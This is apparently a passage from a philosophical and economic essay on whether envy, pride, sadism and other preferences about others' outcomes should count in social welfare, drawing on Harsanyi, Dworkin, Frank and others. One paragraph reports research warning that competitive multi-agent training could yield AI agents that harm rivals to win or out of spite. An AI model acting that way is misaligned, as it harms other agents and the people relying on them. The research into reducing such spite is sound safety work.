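| Inequity averse (*β* = 0.25) | +1 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| Envious and proud (*β* = −0.25) | +1 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| Cares only about rank | 0 | +1 | 0 |

While Bob is well ahead, the first four are indistinguishable. Once he is behind, the sadist still gains from his losses, the envious person no longer cares about them, and the inequity-averse person feels sorry for him. Besides the sadist, only the proud person keeps gaining when someone below her falls further, so pride is closer to sadism than envy is.

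A person who cares only about rank gains nothing by harming someone already below her, or someone so far above her that he would stay above. She wants Bob to drop from just ahead of her to just behind. A runner with this preference wants her rival to finish a second after her and has no reason to prefer that he break his leg, whereas a sadist would prefer the broken leg. But when two people are nearly level, someone who cares about rank may go to greater lengths than an envious person to cause a very small loss, because that loss changes the order.

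Experiments also fit badly with the idea that people attach one fixed negative value to everyone else's payoff. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in a handbook chapter on formulas of this kind, describe an experiment by the economists Andreoni and Miller in which 23 per cent of participants reduced the other player's payoff if that player was better off. Fehr and Schmidt call this behaviour spiteful, but infer that these people value the other player's money positively in some cases and negatively in others. A general wish to harm others would not depend on who had more.

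Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, argue more broadly that neither constant altruism nor constant spite can account for the results. Many people raise a stranger's payoff by giving them money, even with nothing to gain. Many also lower another player's payoff by rejecting a small share of a sum, even though neither player then gets anything. A formula can produce both choices if its coefficient changes with who is ahead, but Russell's cannot because it reduces to a single coefficient.

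Whether people gain when those below them lose also depends on whom they compare themselves with. The economists Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed a formula in which people want their share of the group's total to be close to an equal one, and do not compare themselves with each member separately. Suppose Alice has 10, Bob has 20 and Carla has 6. Alice's share is 28 per cent, less than an equal third. If Carla loses 3, Alice's share rises to 30 per cent, so she gains from the loss of someone poorer than herself. Fehr and Schmidt doubt that people behave like this when they can pay to punish those who contribute nothing to a common fund, because the formula implies that a contributor would be just as willing to punish another contributor as a free rider. But if people do sometimes compare themselves with an average, envy can make those below it benefit from anyone else's loss, as sadism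 would.

### Different motives, same number

A utility formula shows which trade-offs someone is willing to make, but not why. Fehr and Schmidt say that their model does not explain why *α* and *β* are positive. People might dislike inequality itself, or they might want to punish someone who meant to treat them badly. Revenge can also produce a negative coefficient. Russell observes that revenge helps keep members of a community in line, though he thinks a policy of deterrence and prevention could do this equally well.

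The word "envy" also covers more than one motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a relation between two people and some good, in which the envious person is concerned with the rival. A chapter on Econlib, an online library of economics, reports that the economist Hal Varian defined envy as preferring someone else's bundle of goods to one's own. Someone can envy in Varian's sense without wanting the other person to have less. If Alice would rather have Bob's job than hers, but would be delighted for both of them to have jobs like his, her *E* is zero.

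The philosopher Robert Nozick used a table of four possible situations to try to distinguish the envious person from the jealous, the begrudging, the spiteful and the competitive. All five definitions depend on a claim about the table that Edward rejects in *On the definition of jealousy and other emotions*. Edward adds that Nozick's definition of jealousy doesn't capture what Nozick meant by the word. Russell's formula wasn't designed to distinguish these motives, and even a scheme designed to do so may fail.

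In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. They consider a general wish to do others serious harm to be rare in humans, but a wish to punish perceived wrongdoing to be ubiquitous. They list excessive concern for status separately, as another motive that could make conflict worse. Under their definition, someone who harms a rival only to come first is not spiteful, because the harm is a means to her goal.

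The two motives can still be hard to tell apart in practice. Macé and colleagues point out that if developers train several AI agents together and keep whichever scores highest, an agent can improve its chances by harming the others. Training might then produce an agent that harms others in order to win, or one that wants to harm them for its own sake. The two may behave identically while the contest lasts, but they would behave differently in a task where another agent's failure no longer helped them.

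### What the equivalence proves about envy

The formula shows that one objection to sadism applies equally to envy and pride. The objection is that a sadist gains from another person's lower well-being when his own life is no better. The economist John Harsanyi listed both envy and sadism among the preferences to leave out when adding up people's utilities, and someone who agrees with him about sadism only for this reason must also agree about envy to be consistent.

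But most people would say there is more wrong with sadism than this. A sadist wants his victim to suffer, and nothing that leaves the victim unharmed will satisfy him, whereas Alice's envy ends if she catches up with Bob and may never begin if she doesn't know what he has. The formula would also fail to distinguish good motives from one another. Some economists, as Russell notes, treat altruism as a way of getting a "warm glow". Someone who helps Bob for the glow can have the same positive *C* as someone who helps him for Bob's sake, but it would be strange to conclude that they deserve equal admiration.

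The single coefficient on Bob's well-being can also hide the feelings it combines. Suppose Alice's care for Bob is 0.5 instead of 0.1, while her envy and pride stay at 0.3 and 0.2. The three now cancel out, and she makes the same choices as someone with no feelings about Bob, though she is as envious as when she looked like a sadist. Anyone who wants to exclude antisocial preferences therefore has to decide whether to do so before or after combining the terms. If they discard the combined coefficient whenever it is negative, they ignore all of the first Alice's feelings about Bob, including her care for him, and discard nothing from the second. If they remove envy and pride first, both versions of Alice are left with only care for Bob. The algebra gives no reason to prefer either procedure, and separating the terms by observing someone's behaviour is also difficult.

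Alice's motive hardly matters for protecting Bob. If she scratches his car, the damage is the same whether she did it out of envy or for fun, and a machine needs only the coefficients to predict what she will do to him. Her motive matters more in deciding what anybody owes her. When Bob prospers, a sadist misses a pleasure, while an envious person may be in real distress, even if she does nothing about it and would be ashamed to. Both appear in the formula as a lower number. Russell stops short of treating them alike. On page 231 he warns that pride and envy might be essential to self-esteem, and that anyone who proposes to ignore them should first consider the consequences very carefully.

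## The view that relative preferences should count

Ben's distress at Ana's pay rise is as real as a headache, so anyone who gives it no weight has to explain why it doesn't matter when other pain does. Most people who want to count it are welfarists, who judge outcomes only by people's levels of welfare or utility. The source of a loss makes no difference to a welfarist, who would therefore put Ben's welfare after the pay rise at 7, not 10.

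Some welfarists argue that pain is bad and pleasure is good whatever causes them. Others argue that nobody has the authority to overrule what people care about. These arguments lead to different conclusions if Ben never hears about the pay rise. He feels no pain, so someone who counts only feelings sees no loss. But he still prefers not to be behind, so someone who counts preferences will say that things have gone worse for him.

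### Pleasures and pains, whatever their source

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, applied the argument about feelings even to malice. In a footnote he imagines a man who acts from envy or cruelty and enjoys the thought of his adversary's pain. "Even this wretched pleasure, taken by itself, is good," he writes. Bentham grants that it may be faint or short and is bound to be impure, by which he means that pain is likely to follow it. But he holds that until the bad consequences arrive, it is as good as any other pleasure of the same intensity. He called the pleasures of both benevolence and malevolence "extra-regarding", as opposed to self-regarding.

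The philosopher J. J. C. Smart defended the same position in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with his opponent Bernard Williams. He imagines a universe whose only conscious inhabitant falsely believes that others exist and are in torment, and takes great delight in their supposed suffering. Smart thinks this universe is better than an empty one, and better than one whose sole inhabitant grieves over the same false belief, because the deluded sadist is happy and has nobody to harm.

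Smart admits that the case is repugnant but thinks training explains the repugnance. A child who got an electric shock whenever she tasted cheese would come to find cheese disgusting in itself. Real sadists almost always do harm, so people likewise come to dislike sadism itself as well as its results, and can't easily tell the two dislikes apart. This explains how the intuition could be mistaken but doesn't show that it is. Smart says he has little urge to argue with anyone who disagrees, because every actual sadist gives people reason enough to abhor sadism.

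Someone can deny that a sadist's pleasure is good and still hold that an envious person's pain is bad. Suppose the lone inhabitant wrongly believes that everyone else is richer than he is, and is miserable about it. Nearly everybody would agree that the universe would be better if he were cheerful. But his pain being bad doesn't mean anyone else ought to have less, and the easiest way to help him would be to tell him the truth. If only feelings count, the best policy is whatever relieves the pain with the least sacrifice, and in Ben's case that may mean changing how he feels instead of what Ana earns.

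### Who decides which preferences count

In *Fairness Versus Welfare*, the law professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (2003) define well-being to include anything a person values, such as wine, nature, other people's happiness, or the knowledge that vicious criminals get what they deserve. They treat how much each of these matters to someone as a question of fact, to be answered without regard to what the analyst thinks people should value. On this view, an analyst who excludes Ben's envy because she finds it petty is substituting her taste for his.

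Ronald Dworkin calls a preference about what other people get an "external" preference. Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, argue that a planner who ignored all such preferences would have to ignore love for one's children, concern for people in distress and perhaps the pleasure of conversation. A planner who ignored only some of them would need a standard for choosing which. Hostile preferences can also be useful, since people behave better when they expect others to disapprove of wrongdoing. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, reports a related objection about equality from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. If equal concern means giving everyone's wishes the same weight, dropping some of a person's wishes undercounts that person.

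Leaving preferences out can also backfire. Suppose a sadist gets 8 units of utility from his ordinary life and 4 from watching others suffer, while everyone else has 10. If the government counts all his pleasures, he is better off than anyone else. If it ignores the 4, he looks like the worst-off person, and a government that favours the worst off will send him money, some of which he may spend on cruelty. Kaplow and Shavell raise this possibility in a footnote. A badly paid official who takes great pleasure in his rank would benefit from the same mistake. The problem does not arise for a government that adds up well-being, because it considers how much good the money would do a person, not how well off he already is.

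Kaplow and Shavell's question, "Who decides?", is fair, but it sometimes has an answer. Chang notes that in 1984 the United States Supreme Court held that a state could not take a child away from a divorced mother because she had remarried a man of another race. Other people were prejudiced, and the remarriage might well have upset them, but the court refused to give their prejudice legal effect. There is no comparable agreement about envy, so the question is harder to answer there. The legal scholar Lewis Kornhauser (2003) objects to Kaplow and Shavell's inclusiveness for another reason. He argues that once a person's preferences include her views about rights and justice, nobody should add them up as welfarists do. This objection applies to Ben if he thinks the pay rise was unjust, but hardly at all if he just hates being behind.

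### A race in which nobody gets ahead

Economists have a more practical reason to take relative preferences seriously, because these preferences can make everyone worse off. In *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, Frank (2008) gives the example of some job candidates who start wearing expensive tailored suits. The other candidates now look worse to interviewers, so they buy better suits too. Everyone has then spent more for the same chance of getting the job.

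A small model shows how large the waste can be. Suppose everyone is alike and has the utility

*U* = ln *c* − *l*²/2 + 1.5(*c* − *c̄*).

Here *c* is a person's consumption, *l* is her labour, and *c̄* is average consumption. The term ln *c* means that each extra unit of consumption adds less than the one before, and *l*²/2 means that each extra unit of work is more tiring than the one before. The last term is the relative preference. She gains 1.5 for each unit she consumes above the average and loses 1.5 for each unit below it. One unit of work produces one unit of consumption, so *c* = *l*.

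In a large population, nobody can noticeably change the average alone. Each person therefore treats it as fixed and works until another unit is worth no more than the effort it takes:

1/*c* + 1.5 = *c*.

The solution is *c* = 2, since a half plus 1.5 is 2. But everyone else does the same, so nobody is ahead, and each person's utility is ln 2 − 2, or about −1.31. If everyone had stopped at 1, each would have had −0.5. (The minus signs have no significance of their own, since only the differences matter.)

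The table gives one person's utility, depending on what she and the others do.

| | Others consume 1 | Others consume 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She consumes 1 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| She consumes 2 | 0.19 | −1.31 |

She gains about 0.69 by working for the second unit, whatever the others do. If everyone merely promised to stop at one unit, each would have a reason to break the promise.

A 60 per cent tax on earnings solves the problem if the government returns the revenue in equal lump sums. When everyone consumes 1, another unit of consumption would be worth 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 to each worker. She keeps only 0.4 of each extra unit she earns, so earning it is worth 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 to her. This equals the disutility of the extra work, so she has no reason to work more. She earns 1, pays 0.6 in tax and gets 0.6 back, which leaves her with as much money as she earned. The tax raises everyone's utility from −1.31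 to −0.5 because it reduces the reward for trying to get ahead.

The tax rate matches the degree of positionality, which is the share of the benefit of extra consumption that comes from improved relative standing. This share is 1.5 out of 2.5, or 60 per cent, at *c* = 1, and 1.5 out of 2, or 75 per cent, at *c* = 2, where consumption stands before the tax. If a government measured the share before acting and set the tax at 75 per cent, consumption would fall to about 0.72. That is too low, but utility would be about −0.59, still far better than with no tax. *Positional preferences and efficiency in a dynamic economy* (Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner, 2023) suggests that up to 50 or 60 per cent of the benefit of extra consumption might come from relative standing, so the model is at the top of the plausible range.

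The waste also depends on people comparing some things more than others. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, argues that people overspend on the goods they compare most and get too little of the rest. In the model, people compare consumption but not leisure. If they also lost 1.5 for every unit by which they worked more than average, the two comparisons would cancel, and everyone would choose *c* = 1 without a tax. Evidence that people care about relative consumption is therefore not enough to justify the tax unless they also care less about relative leisure.

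### When counting makes a difference

A planner who ignored relative preferences would choose the same tax, so the tax's success is not an argument for counting them. She would maximise ln *c* − *l*²/2, which is also highest at *c* = 1, and she would need the same 60 per cent rate to get people there. When everyone is alike, *c* − *c̄* is zero for each person, so including it does not change the planner's choice.

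Aronsson and colleagues call these two planners welfarist and non-welfarist. The welfarist respects everything people care about and taxes the harm they do to each other's standing. The non-welfarist respects people's preferences except those about relative standing, which she gives no social value, and taxes people for what she regards as a mistake. Aronsson and colleagues list Amartya Sen, Robert Goodin and John Harsanyi among those who would leave envy out, and Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez among the economists who prefer to count positional preferences. In the simple model, the two camps would support the same tax and disagree only about the reason for it.

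Unequal incomes alone don't make the planners disagree. Distances above and below the average add up to zero, so if everyone gives each unit of distance the same weight of 1.5, the comparisons cancel in the total however unequal incomes are. The total changes if some people care more about these comparisons than others, or if being below the average hurts people more than being an equal distance above it pleases them. The planners can also disagree if they give priority to the worst off.

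Boskin and Sheshinski (1976), in *Optimal Income Redistribution When Individual Welfare Depends Upon Relative Income*, assumed that people care about both absolute and relative consumption after tax, and that extra amounts of either matter less to those who already have more. This gives a government an additional reason to redistribute, because moving up matters more to someone near the bottom than to someone near the top. Boskin and Sheshinski (1978), in *Optimal Redistributive Taxation When Individual Welfare Depends upon Relative Income*, considered two aims for the government, the utilitarian aim and maximin, which means making the worst-off person as well off as possible.

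In their working paper, Boskin and Sheshinski also point out that relative preferences might give a government that cares only about the poorest a reason to raise tax rates so far that people work less and revenue falls. Normally it has no reason to do this, because it would then have less to give away. Suppose that at the rate which raises the most revenue, a poor person has 10 and a rich person has 30, and that at a higher rate they have 9 and 20. If the poor person loses 0.2 for each unit by which he is behind, his utility is 10 − 4 = 6 at the lower rate and 9 − 2.2 = 6.8 at the higher one. A maximin government will choose the lower rate if it ignores his envy and the higher rate if it counts his envy, though both people then have less.

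The planners also disagree in one case when everyone is alike. In Aronsson and colleagues' model, people compare themselves partly with foreigners, whose consumption their government can't control. If foreigners make up half of the comparison in the small model above, a government that counts relative standing will want its citizens to consume about 1.44, because some of the extra consumption puts them ahead of people abroad. A government that ignores relative standing will still want 1. Every citizen would prefer 1.44, whatever the foreigners do.

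Ignoring the comparison therefore violates the Pareto principle, which holds that an option is better if everyone prefers it. Kaplow and Shavell mainly argue that any principle that gives weight to something other than well-being must sometimes violate the Pareto principle, and this is an example if only the citizens' preferences matter. But if the foreign government also aims for 1.44, nobody ends up ahead, and utility in both countries is about −0.67 instead of −0.5. Aronsson and colleagues likewise find in their richer model that competing governments have an incentive to bring about the best outcome for the world if they ignore relative concerns, but typically miss it if they count them.

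### Frank's comparison with pollution

Someone who counts a harm may still decide not to act on it. Frank (2004), in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He then turns to the economist Ronald Coase, who saw such harms as reciprocal. A noisy factory harms the doctor next door, but stopping the noise would harm the factory's owner. If the two can't negotiate, Coase thought, the burden should fall on whoever can adjust more cheaply.

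Frank tests this reasoning on purple shirts. Suppose the people who like wearing them would pay $1,000 to do so, and the people who hate seeing them would pay $2,000 to be rid of them. Adding up these amounts favours a ban, but Frank thinks that isn't enough to justify one, because being free to choose one's clothes is worth more than wearing purple on a particular day, and those who take offence may get used to the colour. He is just as cautious about the purely psychological harm of falling behind. He suggests it might be best to let people bear this harm themselves, even if they can't fully adjust to it, because doing otherwise might encourage them to complain.

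His case for a tax therefore rests on costs that don't require envy. American parents who want an average school for their child usually have to buy an average house in the area. When the rich build bigger houses, people with slightly lower incomes do the same, and so on down the income scale. Frank calls this an expenditure cascade. The median new house in the United States grew from 1,500 square feet in 1970 to over 2,300 in 2000, although the median family's real income hardly changed. Parents who don't care about the size of their house still have to pay for a bigger one or accept a worse school.

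Frank and two colleagues looked for such cascades in 181 American school districts. They measured inequality by dividing the earnings of a family at the 95th percentile by those of the median family. After allowing for median income and a few other differences, the median house price was more than $38,000 higher for each one-point increase in this ratio. Median prices averaged just under $125,000, so this is a large difference. But wealthy buyers would drive up the price of land even if nobody compared houses, and the study can't separate this from a cascade.

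Frank models his remedy on pollution taxes. A factory that is very expensive to clean up can pay the tax and keep polluting, while the others cut back. Higher tax rates on top incomes would similarly slow the growth of spending without forbidding anyone a large house. He argues that the rich would lose little, because if they all built slightly smaller houses, each house would look as large beside the others as before.

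A government that gave envy no weight could accept all of this, since schools and house prices matter for other reasons. Frank's argument therefore supports the tax better than it supports the principle that envy counts. Overcoming Bias' *Frank Folds*, a blog post about a later debate between Frank and the economist David Friedman, reports that Frank seemed to abandon status externalities as a justification for redistribution. The post also repeats an earlier worry that supporters of such taxes would apply the argument only where it suited their politics. The worry is reasonable, because the argument for taxing large houses applies equally to extra years of study that only help a candidate overtake other applicants, but few people propose taxing those.

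### Whether counting envy rewards it

If Ben's resentment gives him a claim on resources, he has a reason to cultivate it, or at least to exaggerate it. A colleague who is delighted for Ana gets nothing, which seems intuitively wrong.

The 60 per cent tax mostly avoids the problem, because everyone faces the same rate and gets the same lump sum, so nobody gains by being more envious. But when a government weighs one person's envy against another person's gain, a welfarist needs a different reply. The usual one is that long-run harms also count. If giving in to Ben would make ten other people more resentful, their future unhappiness must be included, and it may well outweigh his present distress. Kaplow and Shavell make a similar point about sadism. They think general disgust at sadistic preferences helps to socialise people and discourage cruelty. So a welfarist can count envy in principle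 and still support a public policy of ignoring it.

This reply works to the extent that envy responds to how others treat it. If it doesn't respond, the reply fails, but the worry about incentives also disappears, because giving in to Ben won't encourage anyone to be envious. Giving in would still be unfair to his good-natured colleague, who gets less than Ben because he minds less. A welfarist has to accept this, just as she accepts that someone with a painful illness has a stronger claim to a drug than someone who has the same illness without pain. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how far Ben could control his envy.

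### Holding down the successful

Because of Ben's envy, Ana's pay rise lowered total utility from 20 to 19. A planner who adds up utilities should therefore stop the rise, even though stopping it would not make Ben's own life better. The maximin government did something similar when it chose 9 and 20 over 10 and 30, which left the poor person with less money.

One reply is that the example leaves out Ana's pride. If she gains the same 3 units from being ahead that Ben loses from being behind, her utility is 15 and his is 7. The total, 22, equals their total well-being, so the planner should allow the rise. But the two feelings may not be equally strong. Another reply is that Ben will get used to being behind, as Rayo and Becker's model predicts, but their model also predicts that Ana will get used to the money.

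A better reply is that the planner could have Ana share the gain instead of blocking the rise. If she gives Ben half, each has a well-being of 11. Nobody is behind, so their utilities are also 11, and both are better off than before the rise. When people can share an advantage with little loss, counting envy favours sharing it over destroying it. The reply fails when sharing is impossible, as with a talent or a happy marriage, because the planner can then close the gap only by making Ana worse off. It is also weaker if Ana would not have done the extra work for half the money.

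Aronsson and colleagues cite a survey by Matthew Weinzierl in which Americans were sceptical of redistribution based on envy, even when it would directly raise welfare. A welfarist who counts every preference, as Kaplow and Shavell do, has to count this distaste too. If enough people dislike giving in to envy, the resulting policy may be much the same as if envy were ignored.

### The sadist's pleasure as a benefit

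Chang retells Sen's case against welfarism, in which a poor person gains at a richer person's expense in one of two ways. The government either taxes the richer person and gives the money to the poorer one, or lets the poorer person torture the richer one and enjoy it. If each person's utility is the same either way, and total utility is higher than before, a welfarist has to say that the torture is as good as the tax.

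The philosopher R. M. Hare dismissed such cases as fantastic. He argued that in real life a malicious desire is very unlikely to outweigh the suffering of its victims, and that people's moral intuitions developed for real life. Kaplow and Shavell similarly expect others to lose more than the sadist gains, and add that people may give up such preferences in the long run if policy does not satisfy them.

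The trouble is that weak desires can outweigh strong ones if enough people have them. Suppose a government could expel a hated minority of 1,000 people, each of whom would lose 100 units of utility. Each person who hates them would gain only 0.01 units, about as much as a slightly better cup of coffee would provide. The victims would lose 100,000 units in total, so the expulsion would raise total utility if more than ten million people wanted it. Many countries have populations several times that size. Chang, following a point of Harsanyi's, argues that this result requires only a large enough majority, not extraordinarily intense desires.

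Long-run harms might outweigh the benefits of expelling a minority, for example if expelling one minority made people hate the next one more. But whether the expulsion was wrong would then depend on whether prejudice can be cured. Chang replies, convincingly, that people would still oppose genocide if they learned that the majority's hatred could never change. So even where long-run harms lead a welfarist to conclude correctly that the minority should be protected, they don't give her the right reason for protecting it.

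This problem about numbers affects envy less. Frank notes that the comparisons people care about are mostly local, and that many middle-class families seem to enjoy seeing how the rich and famous live. A woman who builds a large house may annoy a dozen neighbours but not ten million strangers, and the annoyance of so few people will rarely outweigh anything important to her.

A relative preference could still tip a close decision. If two plans for a new street were otherwise equally good, but one would leave the neighbours feeling poorer, most people would probably see no harm in choosing the other. But if the neighbours objected to the race of the people moving in, the same people would want the council to ignore the objection, however close the decision was. Someone who has both reactions needs a reason to treat envy and racism differently, and a welfarist can't base that reason on the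 amount of distress, which may be the same in both cases.

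## The view that relative preferences should be left out

Many people would want a government to ignore both a majority's hatred of a minority and Ben's envy of Ana's pay, however strong the feelings are. John Harsanyi agreed, because he thought ill will gives nobody a claim on other people's help. He was a utilitarian who wanted to add up people's preferences, so he had to explain why he would leave some out. He did so in two short paragraphs of a 1977 essay, *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, which Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* as one of two modern statements of the utilitarian case.

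### Harsanyi's argument from goodwill

Harsanyi held that only a person's own preferences can finally settle what is good or bad for him. He did correct them for mistakes. A person's "true" preferences are the ones he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind that helped him choose well. This correction already removes some envy. If Ben resents the pay rise only because he wrongly believes that Ana got it by flattering the boss, his true preferences include no resentment. But he may know exactly how she earned it and still mind, so Harsanyi needs a further argument:

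1. People's moral duties to each other rest on general goodwill and human sympathy.
2. However much goodwill someone feels towards one person, it can't oblige them to help him hurt another out of sadism, ill will or malice.
3. A preference belongs in the social total only if it can give other people some duty to help satisfy it.
4. Sadism, envy, resentment and malice are all kinds of ill will.

So none of the four belongs in the total. Harsanyi states the first two premises and assumes the others without stating them. He adds that a hostile person remains a member of the moral community, but that the hostile part of his personality "has no claim for a hearing". Ben's job, health and friendships therefore count as before, and the pay rise brings the total to 22.

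The first premise is hard to reconcile with another part of the essay. Harsanyi also derives utilitarianism by imagining someone who compares two societies as if she had an equal chance of occupying any position in either, with the tastes and feelings of whoever occupies it. Since she might turn out to be Ben, she has to consider how much Ben minds. Her average utility would be 10 without the pay rise and 9.5 with it, so she would reject it. This thought experiment counts envy unless she imagines being Ben without his envy, and nothing in it requires her to do that. Chang suggests basing the theory instead on an observer with equal concern for everyone, who could reasonably refuse to side with one person's hostility to another. That is coherent, but it makes the case for leaving envy out depend on the premise about goodwill.

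A utilitarian like Smart, whom Harsanyi cites as holding the opposite view, would also reject the second premise as it stands. Smart could say that goodwill towards a sadist gives people a weak reason to please him, but goodwill towards his victim gives them a much stronger reason not to. The two views agree about nearly every actual sadist. The main attraction of Harsanyi's premise is that it also protects the victim when there are enough sadists to outweigh the victim's suffering on Smart's view.

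The fourth premise is the weakest where envy is concerned. Ben may not want to hurt Ana. People sympathise with a friend who has been left behind, and they don't think less of him for being upset. Goodwill towards Ben can't require anyone to hold Ana back, so his envy is no reason to stop her pay rise, but his unhappiness may still matter.

### Winning a race and being the best violinist

Harsanyi lists winning a game, having a good job and solving a problem among the things people ordinarily want for themselves, so he evidently didn't regard the wish to win as antisocial. Yet nobody can win unless somebody else loses. If a violinist wants to be the best in her country, that ambition is satisfied equally whether she practises until she overtakes the two players ahead of her or they develop arthritis.

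Perhaps the test should be whether the player wants her rivals to be worse off. She cares how well they play, but she would be glad for them to be rich, healthy and loved, so she bears them no ill will. But Ben bears Ana no ill will either if he minds only that she is paid more. By this test, much everyday envy is no more antisocial than ambition, and Harsanyi's argument excludes envy only when it involves resenting other people's well-being.

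Another possible test is whether the rivals have accepted the contest. Runners enter a race because they would rather compete and risk losing than have no race, so goodwill towards all of them is a reason to hold it. The test fits Harsanyi's wider theory, which judges rules by what would happen if everyone followed them. A rule that lets musicians try to outplay each other benefits audiences by encouraging practice, but audiences would lose if the violinist's ambition also counted as a reason to deny a gifted newcomer a scholarship. So her wish to be the best can be a reason to let her compete without being a reason to hold anyone else back. Ben's case is different, since he and Ana may never have agreed to compete over pay.

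Harsanyi gives neither test. He thought excluding antisocial preferences should be one case of a broader principle, proposed by the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, that people have to respect only each other's legitimate interests. But he regretted that Nelson had offered no clear criterion for which interests are legitimate, and he left the problem for another occasion.

### Dworkin on counting some people twice

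In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin thinks a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity. It would leave out external preferences, which are about what other people get, whether or not they are nasty. A white applicant might want a law school to exclude black students because this improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises them, which is an external one.

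His reason is that utilitarianism appeals to people because it treats everyone's wishes equally. If external preferences count, how well someone does will depend partly on how much other people like or respect him. Dworkin calls this a form of double counting. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, gives an example in which person 1 cares only about his own welfare and person 2's utility is her own welfare plus half of person 1's.

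| | Welfare of person 1 | Welfare of person 2 | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Option B | 6 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

Option A is better if the planner adds up welfare, and option B is better if she adds up utility. The sum of utilities counts person 1's welfare fully in his own utility and at half weight in person 2's, while it counts person 2's welfare only once.

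Envy has the opposite effect. Ben lost 3 units of utility when Ana's well-being rose by 2. Each unit of her well-being therefore adds 1 to the total through her own utility and subtracts 1.5 through his, for a net loss of 0.5. If a government counts Ben's envy, it treats a gain for Ana as a loss.

But this is double counting only if someone has already decided that Ben's preference shouldn't count. Otherwise, the sum counts each of Ana's and Ben's preferences once. Chang makes this objection and reports that Dworkin later said he meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument rather than as the argument itself.

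In his later version, Dworkin imagines a Nazi who wants Jews to get less of what they want because they are Jews. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences have the same weight, so they must think the Nazi's theory is false. According to Dworkin, they therefore can't be neutral towards a preference that expresses it. Chang doesn't see a strict contradiction, since a utilitarian could reject a theory and still count the wishes of those who believe it. The utilitarian would, however, be in the awkward position of sacrificing some people's interests to a theory she rejects, merely because it is popular.

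This argument works much better against racism than against envy. Ben can believe that Ana's wishes matter as much as his own and still hate earning less than she does. The argument would apply if he resented her pay because he thought no woman should earn more than a man, since he would then be denying her equal standing. A government can therefore consistently refuse to count prejudice and still count envy.

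Dworkin's earlier rule excludes more preferences, but it is unclear exactly which ones. Ben's preference is external if it is a wish for Ana to have less, but personal if earning the most in the office is itself a good that he wants. Chang points out that Dworkin never says what counts as a good, and suggests that he may have meant only the holder's sensory or physical experiences. On that reading, Ben's preference would be left out of the total, but so would a wish to win a race, as distinct from enjoying the run.

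### Why benevolence goes as well

A mother's wish for her son to do well is a preference about what somebody else gets, so Dworkin's rule leaves it out along with malicious ones. The son's own interests still count in full, and Ng argues that adding his mother's concern would make him count for more than a child whose mother is indifferent.

The rule has stranger consequences for people who make sacrifices. Dworkin would disregard an ascetic's wish to live on very little so that others can have more, because it depends on an external preference. Chang objects that a planner who followed this rule would have a reason to make the ascetic consume more and to discourage environmentalists from recycling out of conviction. Kaplow and Shavell describe an opera singer who would not sing for the fee alone but does so because she likes pleasing an audience. If that pleasure doesn't count, the rule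 implies that she should not sing.

Chang proposes ignoring people's preferences about how others live but counting their preferences about their own lives, even when these come from moral or political beliefs. The ascetic's preference to eat little would count, but not his preference that his neighbours do the same. This is sensible for moral beliefs, but it would have an odd result for envy. In Russell's example, Alice's envy and pride raise the weight of her own well-being in her utility from 1 to 1.5 and reduce the weight of Bob's. If a planner discarded only Alice's feelings about Bob's well-being, the planner would still count each of Alice's gains one and a half times, and Alice would get more than somebody who never compares herself with anyone. To avoid this, the planner has to remove the effect of envy from both weights.

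Harsanyi's essay excludes malicious preferences from the social total but includes people's concern for their families and friends, which it treats as part of their personal preferences. His argument can explain the difference, because goodwill towards a mother can move people to help her son, but goodwill towards a sadist can't move them to help him hurt someone.

The explanation fails when benevolence is partial and resources are scarce. Suppose a building has one vacant flat, and two people need it equally. Ten residents are fond of one applicant and hope he gets it, while the other has no friends there. Nobody wishes the second applicant ill, but if the residents' affection counts, he loses the flat just as he would if they disliked him. Chang would exclude such partial sympathy too, because it is incompatible with equal concern for everybody. Chang notes that by 1988 Harsanyi had come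 to agree with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded, including altruistic ones. Harsanyi no longer had to explain why kindness counts and cruelty doesn't, but he now shared Dworkin's problem of deciding which preferences are external.

### Laundering as part of deciding together

The political philosopher Robert Goodin offers a more general justification in *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010), an essay first published in 1986. He begins with much the same problem as Sen's comparison of the tax with the torture. He proposes "input filters", which remove certain kinds of preference before anyone adds up the rest.

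Kaplow and Shavell's question, "Who decides?", applies to the designer of any such filter. On Goodin's view, as Chang reports it, the reasons for filtering can come from the decision procedure itself, so the filter doesn't need an outside standard of what is worth wanting. People who choose to settle a question by adding up everybody's preferences have already limited which preferences they can consistently count. For example, a meeting that gives each member one vote can't consistently give weight to one member's wish that another's vote be worth half.

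This argument also rules out prejudice but not envy. The wish to halve somebody's vote conflicts with the procedure, but Ben's wish to earn as much as Ana doesn't, since he can put it to the meeting and accept defeat like anyone else. To filter out his envy as well, Goodin's approach needs another premise about what the members owe each other, such as Harsanyi's premise about goodwill.

Goodin argues in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), a collection that includes the essay, that utilitarianism can be a good guide for public officials without being the best practical guide to personal conduct. Laundering can likewise be a rule only for officials. If a tax office ignores Ben's envy, his sister can still take it seriously. This partly answers the worry that laundering treats envious people as unworthy of attention.

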